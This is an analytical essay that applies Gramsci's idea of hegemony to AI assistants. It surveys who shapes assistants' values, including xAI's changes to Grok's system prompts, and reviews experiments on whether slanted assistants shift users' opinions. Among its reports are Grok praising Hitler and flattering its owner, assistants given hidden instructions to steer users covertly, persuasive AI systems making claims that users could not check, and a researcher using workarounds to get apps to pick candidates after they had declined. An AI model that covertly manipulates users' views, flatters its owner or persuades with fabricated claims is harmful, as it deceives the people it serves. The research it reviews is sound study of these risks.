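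The designers fit the definition much better. They are organic intellectuals in the strict sense, a stratum of specialists that a new industry created along with itself. The assistant is more like a newspaper they edit, except that it writes its own text. Such specialists don't all have to serve the industry. *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis* (2024), which applies Gramsci's types to computing, gives the example of Abeba Birhane, a computer scientist in Dublin who has documented discrimination in AI models and research. It argues that public intellectuals in computing have to decide whose interests to promote.

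### Reach and rivals

A company needs an audience to lead anyone, wherever its values came from. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for September 2026. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) dates that milestone to August. PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had counted 650 million a year before its October results. AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine, has also passed a billion monthly users, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). These totals overlap because many people use more than one product, and a monthly user may have asked only a single question about a recipe.

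The market has a few large companies and many smaller ones. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had six times the web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, but CTV News reported that the company passed a billion users later than it had hoped, as competition increased. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three places in November 2026, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. xAI and several Chinese companies rank below them. Some of the Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model has learned, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Sebastian Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from one of these companies, Moonshot, led the open-weight models in December.

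Open weights limit any single company's control, because users can retrain a model or keep an old version that its developer would prefer to replace. They do not guarantee a different outlook, as the American tilt of the Chinese models shows. Values can also spread between competitors. In April 2026 Musk testified that xAI had partly trained Grok on the output of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. A company that copies a rival's skills through distillation may also copy some of its judgements, even when the owner founded the company to avoid them.

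### What happened when an owner tried to change the answers

Musk's dealings with Grok are the closest thing to a public test of whether an owner can give an AI assistant the values he wants. xAI launched Grok in December 2023 for subscribers to Premium+, a paid tier of Musk's social network X. Grok gave progressive answers about climate change and transgender identity, and Musk promised immediate action to make it more neutral. In February 2025, according to PolitiFact, X users discovered that someone had manipulated Grok to keep it from naming Musk as a source of misinformation. The system prompt included an instruction to ignore any source saying that he or Donald Trump spread misinformation. One of xAI's founders blamed an employee acting alone. In May xAI similarly blamed an unauthorised change for Grok's replies about "white genocide". The company stopped those replies within hours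 and began to publish Grok's system prompts.

In June a user complained that Grok had called right-wing violence more deadly than left-wing violence. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July the system prompt told Grok to assume that the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Fortune (2025) reported that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes himself. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a code change that, for sixteen hours, had revived some older instructions and made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users. It also withdrew the line about political incorrectness, but restored it a week later.

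xAI released Grok 4 in the same week, and users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering. It did this for American immigration policy but not for the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views*, and nothing in its prompt told it to. xAI's explanation was that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and so had looked for the company's. The company then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. In November 2025 Grok began to flatter Musk so lavishly, rating him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, that he blamed users for manipulating it.

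The *New York Times* measured the effect of the July changes by putting 41 political questions to Grok under each of its successive system prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that, when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, the May version declined to answer and the 6 July version named the left. On 8 July Grok's answer allowed for "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July, after xAI had told it not to "blindly trust" mainstream media, its answer called the idea "subjective fluff". Overall, the updates moved more than half of the answers to the right, mainly on government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that about a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. A version that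 xAI sold to businesses without these instructions answered much as ChatGPT and Gemini did, so the changes in Grok's public answers came from the prompts rather than the underlying model.

By the American midterm elections of 2026, the two companies' models had moved much further apart, at least in one artificial test. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97 per cent. GPT picked the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

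Grok's preference seems to depend largely on the material it retrieves. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in its search results for 39 per cent of the answers, and material from X in 41 per cent. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases when the researchers cut off its access to the web, and that they found extra, hidden instructions in some requests. An owner who controls the search results and the instructions may therefore not need to change the model's values. This counts against Zuckerman's view that the outlook of the open web is almost impossible to dislodge.

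Few voters would have met these recommendations. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Convovo used the companies' developer interface, and that the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to pick a candidate. For this reason, OpenAI objected that the study does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Parikh later used simple workarounds to get the apps to answer, and their choices largely matched the earlier results. He was more concerned about indirect questions, such as which issues matter most in an election, where a preference would be harder to spot. Only 8 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they used chatbots for election information.

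### How deep training can go

System prompts are a crude tool. Zuckerman supposes that xAI's engineers had also tried training Grok on the works of Ayn Rand, without success, but some training methods work much better than others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own rate of misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. When the researchers instead trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved but its results in separate audits did not. Explaining a value to a model, or having the model apply it for someone else's benefit, seems to work better than training it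 on the right answers.

Jack Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, was less optimistic seven months later. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who also reported that some methods generalized and one did not. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and neither deals with politics or family duty.

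If the same pattern holds for ordinary values, developers can control what an assistant says on subjects they have thought about and tested, and the training text determines the rest. A company might work hard on how its assistant discusses abortion or a presidential candidate, while people who wrote on the web unknowingly determine how it advises a daughter about her mother. The company would have the least control on subjects where users are least likely to notice a slant. It would still have chosen to sell the assistant, including the defaults it never examined.

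### Who gains

Much of the evidence on how an assistant treats its owner comes from Grok, and it is contradictory. Grok has named Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation and has also ranked him above professional athletes. Both episodes were embarrassing for him. Less obvious favouritism would help a company more, for example if ChatGPT described a lawsuit against OpenAI more gently than Claude or Gemini did.

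There is a better case that assistants' manners serve the companies. Cai and colleagues argue that when an assistant steers a user towards the "ethically preferable" choice, it protects the company from lawsuits and political criticism as much as it protects the user. They also trace the polite, deferential tone to customer service and to raters who judge how an answer feels in the moment. One of the researchers described a personal difficulty to GPT-4, which offered sympathy and a bulleted list of suggestions. The researcher kept typing and felt no better. A version told to be rude asked why the researcher was even thinking about this, and the researcher put down the phone. This is one person's experience, but it shows how a pleasant answer can be better for the product than for its user.

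Advertising worsens the conflict of interest. Chaudhary and Penn (2024) point out in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* that Microsoft promised "new value for advertisers" when it added a language model to its search engine in 2023. They expect advertisers to pay for mentions triggered by a user's own words, or for an assistant that speaks on behalf of a brand. OpenAI has since said that its advertising pilot reached annualized revenue of more than $100 million within six weeks. A company that sells advertisements has a reason to make buying something look like the natural solution to a problem. Revenue figures don't show whether any assistant's advice has changed as a result.

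It is harder to show that the defaults protect the existing order as a whole. In the *Times* test, Grok moved to the right mainly on government and the economy, and kept its progressive answers on many social issues. This fits the Marxist reply that progressive views on such issues do owners little harm. But it could also be that text on the web is more evenly divided on taxation than on discrimination, so a short instruction is enough to shift the answers about tax.

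Many default answers also annoy the people they supposedly serve, including Musk and members of the American administration. Gramsci's theory can explain some of this, because a leading group has to make sacrifices and a class may benefit from ideas that its individual members dislike. But then their annoyance isn't evidence for the theory either. Its defenders would need to show independently that owners are safer with these answers than with others.

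### Two accusations of bias

Conservatives accuse the developers of assistants of a progressive slant. JD Vance, the American vice-president, says that developers will push their politics into every answer. The argument behind this, which is close to Gramsci's, is that an educated class with influence in journalism, universities and technology companies mistakes its own opinions for neutral ones. Developers train assistants on what this class has written and employ its members to decide which answers are fair. People who disagree then find those opinions presented as neutral in a product they need for work. The audits that place models nearer to Democrats than to Republicans support part of this argument, as do GPT's choices in heavily Republican districts. The argument is weaker on motive, since a company gains little by irritating half of its customers. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal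 Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, replies that Vance leaves a possible exception for Musk, the only owner who has been caught pushing his politics into an assistant's answers.

Critics on the left accuse the companies of a corporate slant. Kronlund-Drouault attributes it to the owners' class interests, while Chaudhary and Penn worry more that a few companies will stand between people and the rest of the web. They quote Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who foresaw a language model "on the front end of just about everything". De Kleijn and Fourmont-Fingal argue in *What Kind of World Is AI Building?* that AI, as companies now develop it, is more an "ideological project" than a technical system. On this view, an assistant can use everyone's preferred pronouns and still advise an underpaid cleaner to improve her CV without mentioning a union. The evidence for this argument is weaker,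 because models side with Democrats on most divisive questions, and defenders of property seem unlikely to choose such models unless neither party threatens property.

Both accusations could be correct. In Gramsci's Italy, landowners and industrialists ruled with the help of liberal intellectuals whose ideas they did not all share. Technology companies and educated professionals might have a similar bargain, in which the professionals' outlook becomes the default and the companies get a respectable product. Together they would form a bloc with a leading group. Conservatives have evidence about the content of the answers, and the left has evidence about ownership, but the leadership premise also requires evidence that the content helps the owners keep their position.

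### The coercion in reserve

States have coercive powers that developers lack, and several have used them against assistants. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered the authorities to block Grok after it insulted President Erdoğan and his late mother. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. The United States has gone further with its own companies. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

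In Gramsci's account, coercion falls on people who withhold their consent. In Turkey, Indonesia and Malaysia, it fell on the suppliers, and users lost access to a product regardless of what they believed. This is closer to how the Catholic Church disciplined its intellectuals so that the faithful would keep hearing one doctrine. But none of these governments imposed a doctrine. Turkey acted over insults, and Indonesia and Malaysia acted over images.

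A state that can remove a model can still influence its values without giving an explicit order. A company that lost its best products for nearly three weeks has a strong reason to consider what officials would like its assistant to say. It can act on its guess in post-training, where users would not see it. If companies begin to do this, the state will have more say than they do in whatever leadership they exercise.

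## Influence: whether users' beliefs move

Even a company that controlled every value in its assistant would lead nobody if the answers didn't change what users believed. The influence premise holds that they do. To test it, researchers give some people a slanted assistant and others a neutral one or none, then compare their opinions. The measured shifts range from almost nothing to more than twenty percentage points. The largest come from conversations in which an AI system is openly used to change someone's mind, which is not how hegemony is supposed to work.

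### Finishing other people's sentences

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model that offers to finish people's sentences changes what they think as well as what they write. They asked 1,506 Americans to answer a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest got suggestions from GPT-3. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to praise social media for about half of those it assisted and to criticise it for the others. People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue its side. In a survey later in the same session, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35 per cent of the unaided group.

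The shift was about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) in each direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the range of opinion past about 8 per cent of other people. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the assistant denied that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, as did 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. Haste explains only some of the change in what people wrote. On average, participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without help, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task leaned towards the assistant's side.

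Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the GPT-3 study, followed it with two experiments on 2,582 people (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some had suggestions from a model that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the model's arguments before they started. On a five-point scale, those with suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so new information cannot explain the whole shift. About 30 per cent of the people with suggestions accepted none of them, but their opinions moved too.

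The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Its 1,097 participants had given their opinions weeks earlier. People with a slanted assistant moved towards its side, while the control group did not move. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others immediately afterwards. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of the participants who received suggestions thought them reasonable and balanced. The researchers measured only the short-term effect, so it is unknown whether participants' opinions were still different a month later.

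Surprisingly, a suggestion can change the mind of someone who ignores it. Williams-Ceci mentions several possible reasons. People may bring their opinions into line with what they have just written, infer their beliefs from their own sentences, or simply remember one side's points more easily. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, adds that writers who reword a suggestion in their own tone and attach their own experiences to it carry its framing into their text. The study does not establish cause and effect, but if it is right, the man with the barking dog next door might absorb more of the attitude in his assistant's closing sentence by editing that sentence than by accepting it unchanged.

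In all these experiments the researchers chose the slant, but Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, used GPT-4o with its default behaviour. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email their boss requesting two weeks' leave. Just over half of the participants had autocomplete. The first food it suggested to the Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The average similarity between Indian and American essays (where 1 is the closest match) was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. The Indians' writing moved further towards the Americans' unaided style than the Americans' writing moved towards theirs. A program that guessed the writer's country from the email alone was right 83 per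 cent of the time for emails written without suggestions and 60 per cent for those written with them.

The content changed as well. One Indian who wrote unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family. Another, who had autocomplete suggestions, wrote about new clothes, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". Whether anyone's preferences changed is less clear. Almost the same proportion of Indians chose Christmas as their favourite festival in both groups, three of the 24 who wrote unaided and five of the 36 with autocomplete. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure attitudes, so their experiment shows that a default can change how people express themselves, but not whether it changes what they value.

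This resembles the everyday correction that Gramsci described in his notes on grammar. Autocomplete corrects writers a little at every pause and steers them towards a standard, as a school grammar does, although probably nobody at OpenAI decided that it should suggest Christmas first to people writing about festivals. The pressure is more one-sided than in the conversations Gramsci had in mind. An Indian who replaces "Christmas" with "Diwali" gets better suggestions for the rest of that essay, but the next Indian is offered "Christmas" again. The motives also differ, since Gramsci's peasant in the city wanted to sound like the people around him, whereas these writers mostly wanted to finish a task.

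Gramsci would not have regretted the loss of every local habit. He wanted poor children to learn standard Italian, and an Indian clerk with American clients may be glad to sound American. But the essay about Diwali that leaves out the goddess is no more correct than one that includes her, and the omission only saved the writer time.

### Conversations with a slanted assistant

Political scientists and computer scientists have mostly studied a more visible kind of influence, in which people discuss a subject with a model and then report their views. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues gave American Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral model without telling them which. The model's slant influenced the opinions and decisions of both parties' supporters, even when it conflicted with their own politics. People who recognised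 the bias were influenced as much as those who did not, although people who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less.

In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues found that models favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump without being asked to. Biden's supporters and neutral voters leaned further towards him after conversations with answers more favourable to him, and some Trump supporters became less firm in their support after milder pro-Biden answers. These changes in voters' views were correlated with the tone of the answers, but a voter who was already warming to Biden might have asked questions that drew more favourable answers.

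People can also come across AI answers in search results, without opening an assistant. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment on four publicly debated topics, in which some participants saw a summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Their attitudes, intentions and policy preferences were closer to the summary's stance than those of people who saw no summary. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than summaries halfway down. This setting is very close to ordinary use, but the researchers again chose the slant.

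Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, came closest to testing the influence premise. They compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that models which looked moderate overall often took strongly liberal positions on some topics and strongly conservative ones on others. They also randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy with a model. The voters moved 3.5 percentage points on average towards the model's position, but the whole effect came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue one side. Those conversations moved opinion by more than ten points compared with the others. When the models answered as they normally would, the researchers detected no effect, and they could rule out one as large as the smallest they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

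This is strong evidence against the premise, at least for policy opinions and single conversations. The voters discussed the relevant subjects with models that had positions on them, and the voters' opinions did not measurably change. It also shows why audits of models' values, however good, cannot replace evidence about users.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people talk aloud and got a different result. Their 616 British participants rated, on an 11-point scale, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while the rest recorded a short statement of their own views. The researchers either told the model to hold that feminism had gone too far, told it to hold that feminism had not gone far enough, or gave it no stance. People who talked to the model with no stance still became more favourable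 to feminism. The model was also more persuasive when defending feminism than when criticising it, which suggests that instructions work best when they agree with its existing lean. It flattered nearly everyone, which affected how people felt about the conversation but had no connection with how far their views moved.

The two experiments are hard to reconcile fully. Frantzi and colleagues tested one topic, and a ten-minute spoken conversation may engage people more than a typed one. Their comparison group had nobody to talk to, so part of the shift might come from discussing feminism with any polite partner. An extra comparison group that talked to a friendly human interviewer would have been useful. People sometimes change their minds in conversation without being pushed. In a study of 83 people, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 31 per cent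 changed their opinion after talking to a balanced chatbot, compared with 59 per cent after talking to one that always disagreed.

Both experiments also concern subjects that people know to be controversial, whereas Gramsci was more interested in beliefs that seem too obvious to argue about. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports changes closer to that kind of belief. Such changes would support the premise if an assistant's ordinary defaults produced them, because a person whose moral values have changed will apply the new ones to many decisions.

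### The upper bound

Experiments on deliberate persuasion show how much a single conversation can change people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 18,978 conversations. In most of these, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The strongest human persuaders were competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international championship. They picked the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did. AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

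The AI systems' advantage came from how much they wrote. They normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as a debater, the number fell to about 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

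Most of the effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of the participants five to ten months later. The AI conversations had initially moved these people by 12.9 points, and 1.9 points remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI's nor the human persuaders' effect on donations was still detectable after four and a half months. Any remaining effect is impressive for one short conversation, but the influence premise requires the change to last, and on these figures it would last only if something kept renewing it. The Church, as Gramsci described it, repeated itself tirelessly on the same assumption.

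*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive. The least persuasive was Grok, which is owned by Musk, who has tried most openly to change an assistant's politics.

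Another result is hard to reconcile with any theory in which assistants keep people believing what they already believe. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI system talked with participants about housing, immigration and economic policy, and tried either to strengthen or to weaken each participant's stated view. The attempts to weaken it lowered people's confidence for up to 21 days, compared with a non-political chat. There was no sign that the attempts to strengthen it worked. A Gramscian might have expected the opposite, although a three-week experiment could not detect whether an assistant keeps people from drifting away from a belief.

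### Eight weeks of hidden argument

All the persuasion experiments share a weakness in that the researchers made the conversation happen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to find out what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built one, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. The researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week for eight weeks. After four weeks to get used to the assistant, some participants got a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The others kept the ordinary version. At the end, some of those with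 the ordinary version had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The hidden instruction moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also estimated how people would have voted on a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of the hidden instruction changed the result by about one percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

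One reason for the small effect is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the participants with the hidden instruction had encountered it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, four in ten never saw it mentioned, and it came up in about 3.4 per cent of conversations. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. But rarity does not fully explain the small effect, since Velez and colleagues estimate that even the people who received the argument moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Participants whose habits gave the assistant the most opportunities to make the argument had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views moved no further.

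The participants also noticed the influence a little. On five-point scales, those whose assistant had the hidden instruction rated it about 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for seeming biased. They were slightly less willing to recommend it or to keep using it after the study. They trusted it no less, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else.

These findings most weaken the version of the argument that is closest to propaganda. A company that slipped a political message into unrelated conversations would change few minds and irritate some customers. If it pushed harder, more customers would notice. But hegemony in Gramsci's sense does not depend on slipping in messages, and another test on the same platform more closely resembles how default values ordinarily work. In the third week, before the main experiment began, the researchers paid participants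 to discuss social media with the assistant. The assistant described social media favourably to some participants and weighed the good and the bad for the others.

| Test by Velez and colleagues | How the subject came up | Comparison | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden argument about basic income, eight weeks | The assistant raised it when it could | The ordinary assistant | 0.034 |
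| Favourable slant on social media, one task | Participants raised it because they were paid to | A balanced answer | 0.168, and 0.101 three weeks later |
| Open argument about basic income, one conversation | A chatbot in a survey raised it | A chat about autumn | 0.36 |

The woman who asks about her mother's falls raises the subject herself, as the participants did in the social media test, and wants an answer. That test suggests that a slant in such an answer can have a modest effect, and that more than half of that effect can last three weeks. But the researchers wrote the slant and chose the subject, and Aldahoul and colleagues found no effect when models answered naturally.

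An assistant has many more opportunities to convey values than to argue for a single policy. Anthropic's researchers judged that 44 per cent of a week's conversations with Claude called for interpretation and not mainly for facts, whereas basic income came up in one conversation in thirty. The comparison is rough because the users and products were different, but it suggests that Velez and colleagues measured the effect of far less exposure than users get to an assistant's general outlook. Their study also provides only limited evidence about repetition, which Gramsci thought so important, because even the participants with the most opportunities for persuasion averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks.

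The experiment also left out the people around each participant. Its voters were scattered across three states, and most of their friends and colleagues presumably used other assistants. If everyone in an office took advice from the same assistant, they might correct anyone who departed from what it presented as reasonable, or they might compare answers and grow suspicious. Researchers cannot observe either effect when they assign assistants to isolated individuals. Velez and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only a hidden instruction, whereas a company could retrain the model too, and that the participants knew they were in a study.

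The evidence for the theory's claim about unnoticed influence is mixed. In conversation, the influence that worked best was obvious. Participants rated the open chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than people rated the chat about autumn, and they changed their minds anyway. That is closer to persuasion than to hegemony, although people who cannot tell true claims from false ones are hardly checking the reasons they hear. The evidence from writing help supports the theory better, because people usually failed to notice the slant and their opinions moved by a modest but clear amount. Nobody has yet run the autocomplete experiment for as long as eight weeks.

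### Signs in the wider population

If assistants were changing what whole populations say and think, the change should eventually appear outside experiments. The best-known evidence is about vocabulary. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), examined about 280,000 talks and presentations from academic institutions' YouTube channels. After ChatGPT's release, speakers began to use words typical of its output, such as "delve", more often than earlier trends would predict. Some of them may have been reading out scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write. Using "delve" also doesn't commit a speaker to any particular view. The finding would matter more to the influence premise if the words were ones like "boundary", which carry a judgement about how people should treat each other.

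*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews a broader set of studies. Style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing, and a writer's personality or background has become harder to infer from the text. College application essays written by models resemble those of affluent applicants and vary less within each group. Studies have also found that people soften their accents when they speak to voice assistants, much as Gramsci's country people imitated townspeople. Sourati and colleagues argue that this convergence favours the norms of English-speaking, richer and better-educated people rather than a neutral middle. They expect it to reinforce itself as people absorb the models' habits and write the text that later models learn from.

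Their evidence is much stronger for expression than for thought. If half of Reddit's users had an assistant tidy their posts, the posts would become more alike even if nobody's opinions changed. The claim that people also come to think alike rests mostly on theory and on experiments like those with autocomplete. One part of the theory is quite plausible, however. People tend to match the tone of whoever they are talking to, so someone who has never used an assistant may pick up its manner from colleagues who do. This would restore some of the mutual correction that autocomplete lacks. It would also make the influence harder to measure, because the comparison group would have been influenced too.

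Even if people's thinking were converging along with their writing, the leadership premise would remain open, because studies of vocabulary and style do not test whether any group gains from the change.

### Accepting, negotiating and opposing an answer

Averages can hide people who did not move or who moved the other way. The theorist Stuart Hall, who drew heavily on Gramsci, described such differences in *Encoding and Decoding in the Television Discourse* (1973). He argued that broadcasters build a preferred meaning into a programme, which viewers may accept on its own terms, negotiate or oppose. Viewers who negotiate accept the general principle but make exceptions for their own situation, like a worker who agrees that the country needs wage restraint but goes on strike for better pay. A viewer who opposes the preferred meaning may hear "the national interest" and understand "the interest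 of the ruling class".

There is plenty of evidence that people accept AI assistants as credible. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 84 per cent of the people whose views the assistant shared thought it knowledgeable, and only 15 per cent of those it contradicted thought it was not. Familiarity probably helps. *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people over repeated sessions with a chatbot, found that they considered it more competent and felt closer to it over time. People may even be more willing to believe AI than a human opponent. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to arguments against their own position, and less hostile to the other side, when they thought the arguments came from AI. This could help a polarised country, but it also means that an assistant can get people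 to consider views they would dismiss from a party, a newspaper or a neighbour.

The Indian writers in the autocomplete study mostly negotiated. They changed at least one suggestion in 63.5 per cent of their tasks, slightly more often than the Americans did, but they also accepted more suggestions overall. One kept biryani as a favourite food but accepted the assistant's description of its "rich flavors and spices". A person writing unaided had described a Malabar recipe, with lemon pickle and date chutney. Hall would have recognised this compromise, in which the writer chooses the dish but accepts the assistant's description of it. Negotiation may protect people less than it seems to, since in the study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues even those who rejected every suggestion moved towards the assistant's view.

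People resist an assistant mainly when they think it belongs to the other side. In the study by Aldahoul and colleagues, voters were persuaded less when a model argued against their own party. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this directly in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. They had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic question with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the opposing party, and others read the warning and saw a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with one of that party's politicians. The study's 2026 preprint reports that the warning alone reduced persuasion by 23 per cent and the warning with the photograph by 28 per cent, so most of the persuasive effect remained in both groups.

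A warning that ChatGPT had an unspecified bias its makers were trying to correct did not have the same effect. This may help explain why the warnings about autocomplete failed, since people seem to resist more when they know which side a message favors than when they know only that it is slanted. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) offers similar evidence. Before the conversation, some participants read a card disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and giving its exact instructions, and this reduced the chatbot's effect.

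Very little of this resistance has led anyone to stop using an assistant. Participants in the study by Velez and colleagues said they were a little less inclined to keep using a slanted assistant, but they were being paid to use it, and a slightly lower score on a questionnaire doesn't show that they would cancel a subscription. Opposition of Hall's kind also requires readers to identify the interest behind a message. A Republican reading about gun control can suspect that a Democrat is behind the message. It is harder for a daughter who reads that her mother's independence comes first, because to oppose that advice on the same grounds she would have to know who gains from it, and researchers who study assistants have not agreed on an answer.

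## How such predominance could be measured

Researchers have mostly tested the argument's premises separately, using different models, topics and people. An audit might show that most assistants put an old woman's independence first, and an experiment might show that a slanted assistant changes opinions about fracking. Together, these results still would not show that the shared default changes anyone's view of old age. The argument needs all four premises to hold for the same beliefs and the same people. To test it, researchers would have to find a way to measure each premise and decide beforehand which results would count against it.

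### Turning the premises into indicators

Reach is the share of people who bring a given kind of question to an assistant, and it is much smaller than the share who use one. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from late September 2026. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting. On Velez and colleagues' own platform, abortion came up in 0.04 per cent of conversations, and everyday questions about money and work came up in 4.5 per cent. An assistant therefore has far more chances to influence how people think about a job or a debt than about abortion.

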